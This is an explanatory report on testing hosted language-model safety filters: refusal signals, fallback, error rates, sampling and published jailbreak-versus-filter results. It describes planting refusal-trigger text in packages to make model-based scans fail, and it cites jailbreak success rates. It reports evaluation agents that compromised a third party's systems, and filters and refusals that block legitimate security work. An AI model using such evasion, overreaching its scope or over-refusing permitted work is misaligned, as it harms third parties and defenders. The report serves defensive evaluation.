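# Safety filters on hosted language models: testing and weighing their effects on other risks

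## What safety filters do and which risks they can change

Safety filters are automatic checks that providers of language models run on a model's inputs, its outputs and, if it operates software tools, its use of them. They are used mainly on hosted models, which people access through a provider's app or programming interface (API) instead of running themselves. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models served this way come with built-in mechanisms such as input and output filters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without a provider in between, so whoever runs it decides whether to add a filter.

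Safety filters are also called guardrails or classifiers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces a harmful output. The filter is separate from the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* compares it to a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, so switching it off leaves the model unchanged. The model also has its own learned tendency to decline some requests, which this report calls trained refusal. A tester who confuses trained refusal with filtering will overestimate or underestimate the filter's effect.

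Providers build filters to reduce misuse. The filters can also block people who are defending a system, or push them to another model. These side effects need testing as much as the intended effect does.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a security analyst uploads a server log to a hosted model and asks which machines an intruder reached.

An input filter examines the request, including material beyond the typed question. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The intruder's commands in the log can therefore set off the filter even if the analyst's question is harmless. Some filters also use information beyond the text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for GPT-6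 Astra that include classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, monitoring across several conversations, and a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Two people who send identical words may therefore get different results.

If a request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it. The slide deck *LLM Safety Overview* describes the simplest way to train a model to refuse, which is to collect unsafe requests, pair each with a nearly canned refusal, and add the pairs to the training data. The deck also says that models learn surface patterns of harmful requests instead of the intent behind them, so they refuse harmless questions that look bad and answer harmful ones presented in an unfamiliar form. Refusal rates vary a good deal between models. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's restrictions), Astra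 refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Changing the model can therefore change the measured rate of misuse even if the filter stays the same.

An output filter then checks the answer and can cut it off partway, though the reason may not be the one a tester expects. Google's enterprise platform has a separate stop code for sensitive personal information, so an answer that listed the intruder's victims by name might be cut off for privacy reasons rather than for hacking.

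The signal an analyst's software receives when a filter fires depends on the service. The signals below come from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google's *Safety settings*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and Google's page on content filters.

| Service | Signal when a filter fires | What is left of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | A normal response (HTTP 200) with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category | Nothing, or a fragment that the caller should discard |
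| Google's Gemini API | An error (HTTP 400) with a code such as "safety" | Nothing |
| Gemini on Google's enterprise platform | A response with a block reason for the prompt or a stop code for the answer | An empty content field |
| OpenAI's API, cybersecurity checks | An error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer | Whatever arrived before the error |

A test program that checks only for error codes will log a refusal from Anthropic's API as a successful call with an empty answer. The API uses the stop reason "refusal" for both kinds of decline. Anthropic explains in a billing guide that the policy category identifies the classifier that blocked the request. A model can also decline in ordinary prose, and then someone has to read the answer to detect the refusal.

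OpenAI's "cyber_policy" code is ambiguous in a different way. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can mean that a single request looked suspicious. It can also mean that OpenAI has suspended access after a run of suspicious traffic, either for one user or, if the customer sends no identifiers for individual users, for the whole organisation. A tester who sends a batch of harmful prompts and then a batch of harmless ones could therefore record many blocks that the harmless prompts did not cause. Sometimes an extra check only delays a response, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* notes.

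Anthropic also uses fallback, a gentler outcome than a block. In its apps, when the filter stops a cybersecurity request on Opus 5, the request runs again on the less capable Opus 4.8, with a visible notice. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. API customers have to turn fallback on. Once they do, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, and may send later turns straight to that model without the marker that shows a handoff. Anyone who doesn't record which model answered will score the weaker model's work as the stronger model's.

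An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files. If the analyst also asks an agent to lock the intruder out, another layer of safeguards can apply. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The review runs while the agent works, so an action may finish before the monitor stops the conversation, and stopping it does not undo the action. The monitor does not cover one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text requests, and for some requests on the other it can send an alert but cannot stop the agent. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each proposed action before it runs, but customers have to build that check themselves.

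### Five kinds of risk

Published lists of AI risks run very long; *LLM Safety Overview* cites one with 314 entries. The deck's own advice is to separate two risks only where they call for different remedies. By that standard five categories will do for testing a filter:

- Misuse by users: someone asks a model for help in harming others and gets it.
- Harm to defenders denied help: people protecting a system lose time or information because a filter or a trained refusal stops their work.
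- Software supply-chain failures: an attack reaches its victims through code they depend on, such as a package or an open-source project, and a check that used a model failed to catch it or an agent helped to cause it.
- Unsanctioned actions by agents: an agent acts outside the scope that its operator set.
- Exposure of confidential data: passwords, personal records or business secrets reach someone who should not have them, either in a model's answer or because a user sent them to an outside provider.

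OpenAI makes the same distinction between misuse and unsanctioned action. It plans separately for malicious people who use the model and for a model that causes harm with no malicious user involved. A filter on requests is a natural defence against malicious users, but it does much less to stop harm by an agent whose instructions were innocent, so providers now also monitor actions.

### How a filter changes risks it was not built for

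Filters block protective work because defenders and attackers use the same kinds of material, such as exploit code, malware samples and lists of stolen credentials. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that their cyber safeguards can stop legitimate work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse an intruder's commands with hosted models in July 2026, but the providers' filters blocked the requests.

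Attackers can also trigger a filter deliberately. Because the checks cover files and web pages, someone without an account can set off the filter by writing text that the model will later read. For instance, a malware author could plant a passage in a package so that a model asked to analyse the file refuses or is blocked. This refusal trigger text would make the scan end with no verdict instead of "malicious". Anthropic confirms the mechanism when it warns that content a user did not type can cause a fallback. Any damage depends on how the scanning software handles a missing verdict, since some software may let the file through.

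Blocked users go elsewhere, which can raise or lower risk. Hugging Face's responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company. A defender who switched to a less careful hosted service would expose more data than before. If a malicious user switches to a self-hosted model, no provider can monitor what they do with it, and the provider that blocked them counts the block as prevented misuse even though the misuse may have gone ahead.

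The last way filters can affect other risks is through testing. To find out what a model can do, or would do if no filter intervened, testers need runs in which the provider has agreed to disable the filter. If the test environment leaks, actions the filter would have stopped can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part. OpenAI says that in the Hugging Face incident, agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised a third party's systems. Based on its own retrospective tests, it believes its production safeguards would have prevented this. If OpenAI is right, the attack was helped both by the lack of filters on the attacking side and by the working filters on the defending side.

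### The two kinds of error

A filter and a model's trained refusals together block some requests and let others through. Each request is either harmful or legitimate, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Prevented misuse | Missed misuse |
| Legitimate request | False block | Help given |

A legitimate user who gets a fallback answer from a weaker model loses something, but less than one who gets no answer, so testers have to decide before the test how to count fallback answers.

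Most filters do not produce a plain yes or no. They produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the arithmetic for their own filter, a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a raw number to each of the two words, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe", and the probability that the text is unsafe is

p = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u)).

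The filter blocks when p is at least τ, the threshold. A lower τ is stricter.

In an invented example, four harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and four legitimate ones score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. With τ at 0.7, the filter blocks two harmful requests and no legitimate ones. At 0.5 it blocks three harmful requests and one legitimate one, and at 0.3 it blocks all four harmful requests and two legitimate ones. Lowering τ never unblocks a request, so it can't increase missed misuse or reduce false blocks. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, no setting of τ eliminates both errors. Reducing both requires a classifier that scores the requests differently, perhaps because it is better trained or has more information about who is asking.

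Setting names are a poor guide to strictness. Wang and Li call 0.3 the low threshold, but it is their most sensitive setting. Google's "Block few" setting is called "block_only_high" in code. Google's "Off" setting turns off only the adjustable filters. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, these are off by default on recent Gemini models, but built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks, stay on and customers cannot disable them. A run with every slider at "Off" is therefore still subject to some filtering.

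A threshold based only on the probability that content is unsafe also leaves out how severe the harm would be. Google says its Gemini API blocks this way, while the API on its enterprise platform uses both probability and severity by default. Greater severity is a good reason to accept more false blocks in some fields than in others. Anthropic cites the risk of catastrophic misuse as its reason for the strict biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model.

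Providers publish little about how often their filters err, but Anthropic's billing rules give some indication. As of September 2026, the company charges for requests it blocks before any output if they involve biology, the development of frontier language models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because its false-positive rates are lowest in these areas. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks, presumably because legitimate security work triggers the filter more often. Even the low rates may understate how often legitimate work is blocked. The Fable models are meant to pass a large fraction of the biology questions that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm) to a weaker model. If a vaccine researcher's question is among them, Anthropic may well count it as a correct detection, although it is a false block in the table above.

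### Content safety and security

Content safety is about whether a text is harmful to produce or read, such as a threat, hate speech or instructions for a crime. Security is about whether an attacker can make a system do something its owner did not intend. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Calling a filter for cyber misuse a "security" filter is misleading, because it is a content filter that covers hacking. It protects other people from the user but does not stop an outsider from attacking the user's own system through text planted in a file.

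Many vendors sell content moderation and protection against prompt injection under one name. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* uses an industry list of security vulnerabilities to present a product from the internet company Cloudflare, but the component inside was Llama Guard, Meta's content-moderation model, and protection against prompt injection was still only planned. Wang and Li cover content safety, manipulation of the model and data leakage in one platform, with a separate component that finds and masks sensitive data. Their main result for English prompts is an average F1 score of 87.1 over six public test sets, most of them built for content moderation. F1 falls with either kind of error, so it does not show whether the filter misses attacks or blocks ordinary users, and an average over mostly moderation sets is weak evidence about prompt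 injection. A buyer who needs protection from text planted by an attacker has to test for that separately.

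## Choose the configurations, measures and sample sizes

A filter test gives a result for one configuration on one day. Providers change their models, their filters and the rules for switching between models, sometimes without changing the model's name. Before comparing results, a tester needs a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the run.

### Record what the test ran on

| Item | What to write down |
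|---|---|
| Model | The version requested and the version named in the response |
| Route | App, coding tool, API or cloud reseller; streamed, single or batch |
| Instructions | The full system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool descriptions and files |
| Filter settings | The threshold for each category, as a number or code, and the scoring method |
| Access | Account, project, user identifier, any verified access, any earlier warnings |
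| Fallback | Models allowed to take over, and the model that answered |
| Request | Time and time zone, request ID, raw response |

OpenAI asks customers who report a suspected false block for the exact message, the model, the product, the time and the request ID, so a record of these details also supports an appeal.

The model version in the response matters because the requested name can be an alias. OpenAI warns that the aliases for its cyber models can point to different models over time and for different customers. The adjustable filters on Google's enterprise platform have no version number of their own. Google leaves them unchanged for a model it has already released, but moving to a newer model may change them.

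The same model can give different results depending on how it is accessed. OpenAI's cyber safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool, and the security company JFrog also found differences between apps and APIs. Google's web console scores content by probability alone, so a threshold chosen there may block different answers in the enterprise API, which also counts severity. On Anthropic's API, if a filter cuts off a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts again without the partial text.

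Test instructions can themselves trigger a filter. Many test programs tell a model to write its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic has a separate filter category for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, and wording in a system prompt or tool description can trigger it. A tester who counts all blocks together would wrongly attribute these blocks to the cyber filter.

The record should include each filter's numerical threshold, because setting names can mislead. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) calls a filter with a threshold of 0.8 "strict" and one with a threshold of 0.5 "mild", although the 0.5 filter blocks more.

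The record should also include the account's history, because a suspension can affect later runs. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation gets a warning email before it loses access to GPT-5, usually after high-risk requests have continued for more than seven days. OpenAI says it cannot currently reverse a block on a single user identifier. It is sensible to agree the harmful prompts with the provider beforehand, run the legitimate prompts first and give each set its own identifier.

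Fallback needs the most care. Anthropic's default setting chooses the fallback model by policy category, but Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model, so a tester who wants fallback should name the models. If a named model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, and heavy load can then look like a stricter filter. It is better to leave fallback off when counting blocks. Anthropic also keeps a record for one hour of which model took over. The record is shared across an organisation and matches conversations by their opening content, so a second run of the same conversation may skip the model under test and go straight to the weaker one.

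Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each answer. If a tester reaches Claude through another company's cloud, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and gives a warning.

### Tell a filter's block from a trained refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists input validation failures, which return error code 400, as a third outcome alongside filter stops and refusals in ordinary prose. On Google's Gemini API, the same code can mean a safety block, so each service needs its own rules for classifying outcomes.

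Sorting the responses works best in a fixed order. The tester first removes technical failures (rate limits, overloads and dropped connections) and should rerun those requests, because the failures aren't evidence about safety. The tester then separates out the responses with a filter code. Finally, a person or a separate model reads the remaining responses to find the trained refusals.

Testers need the stop code to determine why an answer was cut off, because the text alone is weak evidence. On Google's enterprise platform, an answer can stop because an adjustable filter fired ("SAFETY"), because a fixed filter found prohibited content or personal data, because the answer resembled a published source too closely ("RECITATION"), or because it reached its length limit ("MAX_TOKENS"). The cause can be unclear even with a code, since Anthropic's policy category is sometimes empty. Such cases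 need a label such as "stopped, cause unknown".

Software between the API and the tester can hide the code that marks a filtered or refused response. Microsoft's *Content filter* explains that a filtered answer carries the finish reason "content_filter" and may be incomplete. Pydantic notes that its Python library for building agents raises an error by default only if such a response is empty. Any partial text passes through as ordinary output. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can carry the stop reason "end_turn", as if the agent had finished normally, and in its batch service a refused request is marked "succeeded". Testers can avoid these problems by logging the raw response.

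### Compare four cells

The codes show which layer acted, but not what would have happened without the filter. An input filter acts before the model can refuse, so the requests logged as blocked by the filter include those the model would have declined anyway.

To separate the two effects, a tester sends the same prompts to a more restrictive and a less restrictive model, each with the filter on and off. The filter-on runs use the provider's filter as deployed, and the provider disables it for the filter-off runs. The invented results below show how many of 1,000 harmful requests got help.

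| | Filter on | Filter off | Outcomes the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More restrictive model | 60 | 300 | 240 |
| Less restrictive model | 120 | 800 | 680 |

Suppose the filter blocked 850 requests in both filter-on runs. The logs would make it look equally useful on both models, but on the restrictive model it changed only 240 outcomes, because trained refusals would have stopped most of the rest. A provider that deployed the restrictive model and reported 850 prevented cases would overstate the filter's contribution more than threefold. Repeating the four runs with legitimate requests shows how many the filter blocks that the model alone would have answered.

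Ideally the two models differ only in how readily they refuse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two such pairs in *TRACE*, a benchmark for safety filters. Each pair matched an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, with an "abliterated" copy, edited to suppress its refusals while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Two hosted models usually differ in ability as well, and a weaker model may give a malicious user less help even if it refuses less often.

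The filter may also differ between rows, since Anthropic sets safeguards for each model individually. If it does, only the comparison within a row isolates the filter's effect.

A provider may already offer a pair of models that a tester could use for one of the comparisons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that Fable 5 has. Before treating the two as filter-on and filter-off versions of one model, a tester should ask Anthropic whether they differ in any other way.

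### What a tester can compare without the provider

Without the provider's cooperation, a tester has only the filter-on column. The filter cannot have changed more outcomes than the number of requests it blocked, so that column still gives an upper limit. In the example, the tester could conclude from the restrictive model's log only that the filter changed between 0 and 850 outcomes. The limit is often more useful for legitimate requests. If the filter blocked 3 of 1,000, turning it off could have helped with at most 3.

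Customers can experiment more freely with the filters they control themselves:

- On Google's Gemini API they can change the threshold for one category at a time.
- A "detect" mode returns what the filter found without blocking anything, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.
- Microsoft's *Content filters* describes a similar "annotate only" mode, which needs Microsoft's approval for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.
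- Google's enterprise platform has a restricted "BLOCK_NONE" setting that returns the filter's scores without blocking. Its "OFF" setting returns no scores.

The modes that report without blocking record the filter's verdict and the model's answer in the same run, so random differences between runs don't affect the comparison. But these modes test only the filter that the customer controls, and the provider's own misuse classifiers may still be active.

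Switching to an older hosted model does not give a filter-off run. Anthropic has used classifiers on streamed answers since its Claude 4 models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how GPT-5.3-Codex passed high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, so a run on GPT-5.3-Codex could also mix answers from both models unless the tester sorted them by the API's request logs.

Testers can also fill all four cells on their own machines, using an open-weight model, an edited copy of it and an open filter such as Llama Guard. The results would not carry over to a hosted filter, but testers would find faults in the prompts and test software before a provider spends time on a filter-off run.

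### Define the rates

Three measures cover most of what a tester needs:

- False-block rate = legitimate requests stopped ÷ all legitimate requests
- Missed-misuse rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests
- Precision = harmful requests stopped ÷ all requests stopped

Wu and colleagues use the first two rates for a filter on its own and call them the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For a deployed system, "stopped" includes refusals the model learned in training, so a tester should report each rate for the whole system and how much of it came from the filter. The tester should also list fallback answers in a separate column.

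Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests blocks 950 and misses 50. If it also blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, it makes 4,995 false blocks. Of the 5,945 blocked requests, 950 are harmful, so precision is about 16%. About five out of six blocks are of legitimate requests, even though the filter makes the right decision on more than 99% of all requests.

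In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-block rate,

precision = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise precision only to 17%. To make half of all blocks correct, the provider would have to cut the false-block rate from 0.5% to about 0.095%. Nobody knows h exactly for a real service, so calculating precision for several values of h is useful. If 1% of requests are harmful, the same filter's precision is 66%.

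The formula also shows why precision on a benchmark can mislead. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a filter with the same error rates as the one above would have a precision of 99.6%. F1 scores have the same weakness because they combine precision with recall. The false-block and missed-misuse rates do not depend directly on the mix of harmful and legitimate requests, so benchmark results for them are a better guide to real use, if the test prompts resemble real ones.

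An average false-block rate can also hide a group that receives most of the false blocks. Suppose security work makes up 1% of the legitimate requests in the example, or 9,990 requests, and all 4,995 false blocks are of these requests. Security workers would have half their requests blocked, while the service would correctly report a false-block rate of 0.5%. Whether 16% precision is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

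### Count an agent's tasks as well as its calls

An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and a single block can interrupt it. If each call has an independent probability p of a false block, the chance of at least one block in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.5% per call and n = 200 calls per task, the filter would interrupt 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, of tasks. A filter that rarely interrupts a chat could therefore interrupt most long tasks. To interrupt only 5% of these 200-call tasks, it would have to interrupt about 0.026% of calls, or one in 3,900.

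The calls in a real task are often not independent. An agent usually resends the earlier conversation with each call, so a log line that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes the triggering turn, rewords it or clears the conversation. The chance of a block also varies between tasks. An agent tidying a spreadsheet may never trigger one, while an agent reading malware may trigger one on every call. Even unrelated tasks are not independent if they share an account, because a suspension stops them all.

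The rate of false blocks per call doesn't determine the share of tasks interrupted. In a test of 1,000 tasks with 200 calls each, a filter that wrongly blocks 1,000 of the 200,000 calls has a false-block rate of 0.5% per call. It interrupts 5% of the tasks if 50 tasks have 20 blocks each, but all of them if every task has exactly one.

The tester therefore has to count directly how many tasks had at least one block and how many failed because of one, and record the call at which each task's first block came. Fallback complicates the count because, after one handoff, a weaker model may do the rest of the task without any further block, so the results should also give the share of calls each model answered. Helper agents need separate logs. On Anthropic's API the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a block can stop a helper where the main agent would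 have continued on the fallback model.

### Choose sample sizes

Running the same prompts in both configurations gives a more precise comparison than using two different sets. For example, suppose 200 legitimate prompts go to a model with its filter off and then on, and the number stopped rises from 12 to 24. With two separate sets of 200 prompts, that increase of 6 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 11.6 points.

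If both runs use the same prompts, the tester can look at the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose 14 were stopped only with the filter on, and 2 only with it off because models do not always answer the same prompt the same way. The interval then narrows to about 2.2 to 9.8 points. Interleaving the two configurations in random order, within a few hours, keeps a change on the provider's side from being mistaken for an effect of the filter.

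A test with no failures needs an interval too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n. After 0 failures in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

| What the test should establish | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| Rate below 3%, with no failure seen | 100 |
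| Rate below 1%, with no failure seen | 299 |
| Rate below 0.5%, with no failure seen | 598 |
| Rate below 0.1%, with no failure seen | 2,995 |
| A rate near 0.5%, to within 0.2 points either way | about 4,800 |

For agents, a trial is a whole task, which makes the lower rows expensive.

Many published tests are much smaller. Abdulkadir compared 48 combinations of filter and system prompt, using 50 prompts for each of three kinds of request. Turning on the "strict" filter without extra safety instructions reduced successful malware requests from 24 of 50 (48%) to 19 (38%). The 95% intervals are about 35% to 62% and 26% to 52%, so chance could easily explain the difference. In a faster search, he used only 10 prompts of each kind. Even if no request had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 26%. He then retested the best five combinations on all 50 prompts, which helps,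 and he acknowledges that the intervals are wide.

Runs of the same prompt tend to agree, so repeating a prompt adds less information than testing a new one. If ρ is the correlation between runs of one prompt and m is the number of runs per prompt, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, ten runs of each of 20 prompts produce 200 results, but if ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 36 independent results. Results are also correlated across rewordings of one prompt and across tasks built on the same code repository.

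Adding distinct prompts usually improves precision more than adding repeat runs of the same prompts. A simple way to estimate confidence intervals is to resample whole prompts, each with all its runs, and measure how much the result varies. UK AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations in which results fall into nested groups.

Testers should fix the rule for ending a test in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first favorable result will tend to report rates that are too good. UK AISI's optstop tool uses a better criterion, continuing where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimates are precise or stable.

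### Check the scoring

A larger sample doesn't correct scoring errors. The easiest way to detect trained refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". This method wrongly counts "I can't find any sign of the intruder on this server" as a refusal, along with an apology followed by working malware, and it misses a refusal that politely changes the subject. It can also mistake a filter's block for a trained refusal, because AWS's guardrail, in its blocking mode, replaces the answer with a set message that may read just like one. Keyword search is good enough for picking out cases to read, but not for calculating the final refusal rate.

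Testers often use another language model as a judge. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public sets of prompts that ask for malicious code. They recommend a panel of judges from several vendors, with a rule such as three votes out of five, because a single model tends to be biased when it judges answers from models like itself. They also want testers to report agreement between judges as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

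κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label dominates. If two judges each labelled 95% of answers "refused" at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. None of the 13 prompt sets came with a chance-corrected agreement statistic for its refusal labels.

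Model judges can also agree on a wrong label. Wu and colleagues labelled *TRACE* by majority vote among three models, and people intervened only if no model in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation. A filter's score on this benchmark therefore largely measures agreement with those three models. Young and Moody describe the lack of human labels for checking model judges as a recurring gap in the field.

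Small judging errors matter most for rare outcomes. Suppose 2% of answers give harmful help. A judge that spots 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers will report 4.7%, more than double the true rate. If people label a random sample of the answers, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − wrong-flag rate) / (detection rate − wrong-flag rate).

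Here that gives (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 2%. A hosted judge's provider may also block the harmful text the judge is supposed to grade. A tester who counts these missing grades as refusals will make the system look safer than it is.

The choice of prompts also limits the comparison. The sets that Young and Moody reviewed range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and measure different things, so a refusal rate on one is weak evidence of the rate on another. In unpublished work, they found that 13 coding models refused requests for harmful explanations more often than matched requests for harmful code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If a tester changed the share of code requests between two runs, the overall refusal rate could therefore change a lot even if the filter had no effect. All four cells need the same prompts, with separate refusal rates for code and explanations.

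Using the same classifier to block answers and to grade them is a more basic error. If the classifier fails to recognise a kind of malware, the filter lets it through and the grader then marks it safe. Abdulkadir acknowledges this limit in his study, and his figures show other odd effects of the design. With no filter, the classifier flagged the answers to 42% of the benign prompts as harmful. Abdulkadir treats this figure as a stand-in for excessive refusal, but it can't be a false-block rate, because no filter was running to block the answers.

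In the malware tests, a filter that replaced every answer scoring 0.5 or more reduced the share that the classifier flagged only from 48% to 44%. If the classifier used the same cut-off for grading, it should have flagged almost nothing. It scores the prompt and answer together, so the malicious prompt may have kept the score high even after the filter inserted a refusal. Abdulkadir suggests separate grading models or human evaluation. Reading a few dozen of the replaced answers would show whether the classifier was scoring the answers or the prompts.

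## Measure how much misuse the filter prevents

A filter prevents misuse only when it blocks useful help that the model would otherwise have given to someone planning harm. Its benefit is therefore the number of harmful requests that get useful help with the filter off, minus the number that get it with the filter on.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They added an input classifier and an output classifier to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained both on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Of a set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers on.

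The same paper also reports results on prompts sampled from a red-teaming programme, in which outsiders earned rewards for attacking the system. Of these prompts, 14% succeeded against the model alone, a much lower rate than in the first comparison, and 0.5% succeeded against the model with an earlier pair of classifiers. The filters cut successful attacks by roughly 95% in both comparisons, but they changed the outcome of about 82 in every 100 attacks in the first set and only 13 or 14 in the second. Sharma and colleagues had removed from the first set any prompt that failed even on a model without safety training, and they suspect that the red-teamers had often altered their questions to get past the safeguards. A tester should therefore report the raw success rates with and without the filter, and how the attacks were chosen.

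### Test the whole system

Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually test it on a model without filters. Someone attacking a hosted service also has to get the prompt past an input filter and the answer past an output filter, so the published success rate is too high for the deployed system.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 417 harmful prompts from public test sets, paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, and ran published jailbreaks against seven models and six filters. They report two rates for each combination. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals on which the model without a filter gave harmful help, as judged by GPT-4. The pass rate is the share of harmful prompts that the filter missed at both input and output, whether or not the attack worked.

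Neither rate is the success rate against the deployed system, which requires an attack to work and to go undetected. If a is the attack success rate and b the pass rate, the deployed rate lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

One jailbreak succeeded on 97% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo without a filter. Five of the six filters caught all its prompts at the input, so its success rate with any of them in place would be zero. The sixth, GradSafe, which reads a model's internal gradients, missed 47% of the prompts, so the success rate with it in place would be between 44% and 47%. Another jailbreak succeeded on only 12% of goals without a filter, and OpenAI's moderation filter missed 43% of its prompts. At most 12% could have both evaded the filter and succeeded, so most of the prompts it missed would have failed anyway. A tester who has the individual results can calculate the exact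 rate by counting the attacks that both worked and went undetected.

Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks, which is probably right for the attacks they tried. But most of those attacks were built to beat a model rather than a filter, and a determined attacker will adapt to the filter too. Results on a fixed set of old attacks are best read as showing how well the filter stops people who copy known methods.

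### Read detection and false blocks together

Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on the harmful and harmless prompts without any jailbreak. They measured time per sample separately, on conversations from one jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
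| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3, a reasoning model used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard had some of the lowest pass rates in the jailbreak tests, but the table shows that it also blocked every harmless prompt. Xin and colleagues count it among the effective detectors, which is misleading because a filter that blocks everything will look excellent when tested only on attacks.

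The study's text gives the times in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model. The o3 filter also cost $0.0096 per sample, or about $9,600 per million samples. That may be reasonable for auditing a small number of risky exchanges, but it is expensive for screening all of a service's traffic. The false-block rates are likely to be higher than on ordinary traffic, because each harmless prompt, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, closely resembled a harmful one.

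Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms as they stood before March 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems. The team set every filter to its strictest level, used the same underlying model throughout, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. The three platforms' input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of the jailbreaks, and 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of the harmless prompts, respectively. The third platform blocked two more jailbreaks than the second, 114 against 112, but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts.

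Unit 42 also ran the jailbreaks with only the output filters on. These blocked two, one and none of the 123 answers. The model had often refused, which left nothing harmful to block, so the low counts don't necessarily mean the filters were bad. They show that an output filter may add little to a model that already refuses well.

More recent results come from *TRACE*, the August 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They tested 18 filter models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the answers and written reasoning that four models produced in response. The filters did best on prompts, with an average F1 of 75.75%, compared with 70.53% on final answers and 66.31% on reasoning. Their errors leaned in different directions:

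| Tendency | Filter models |
|---|---|
| Block too much | ShieldGemma (both sizes), LlamaGuard-2 |
| Miss too much | LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-3-8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard, GPTSafeGuard |
| Roughly balanced on prompts | PolyGuard-8B: misses 9.58%, wrongly blocks 9.11% |
| Roughly balanced on answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B: misses 10.60%, wrongly blocks 14.76% |

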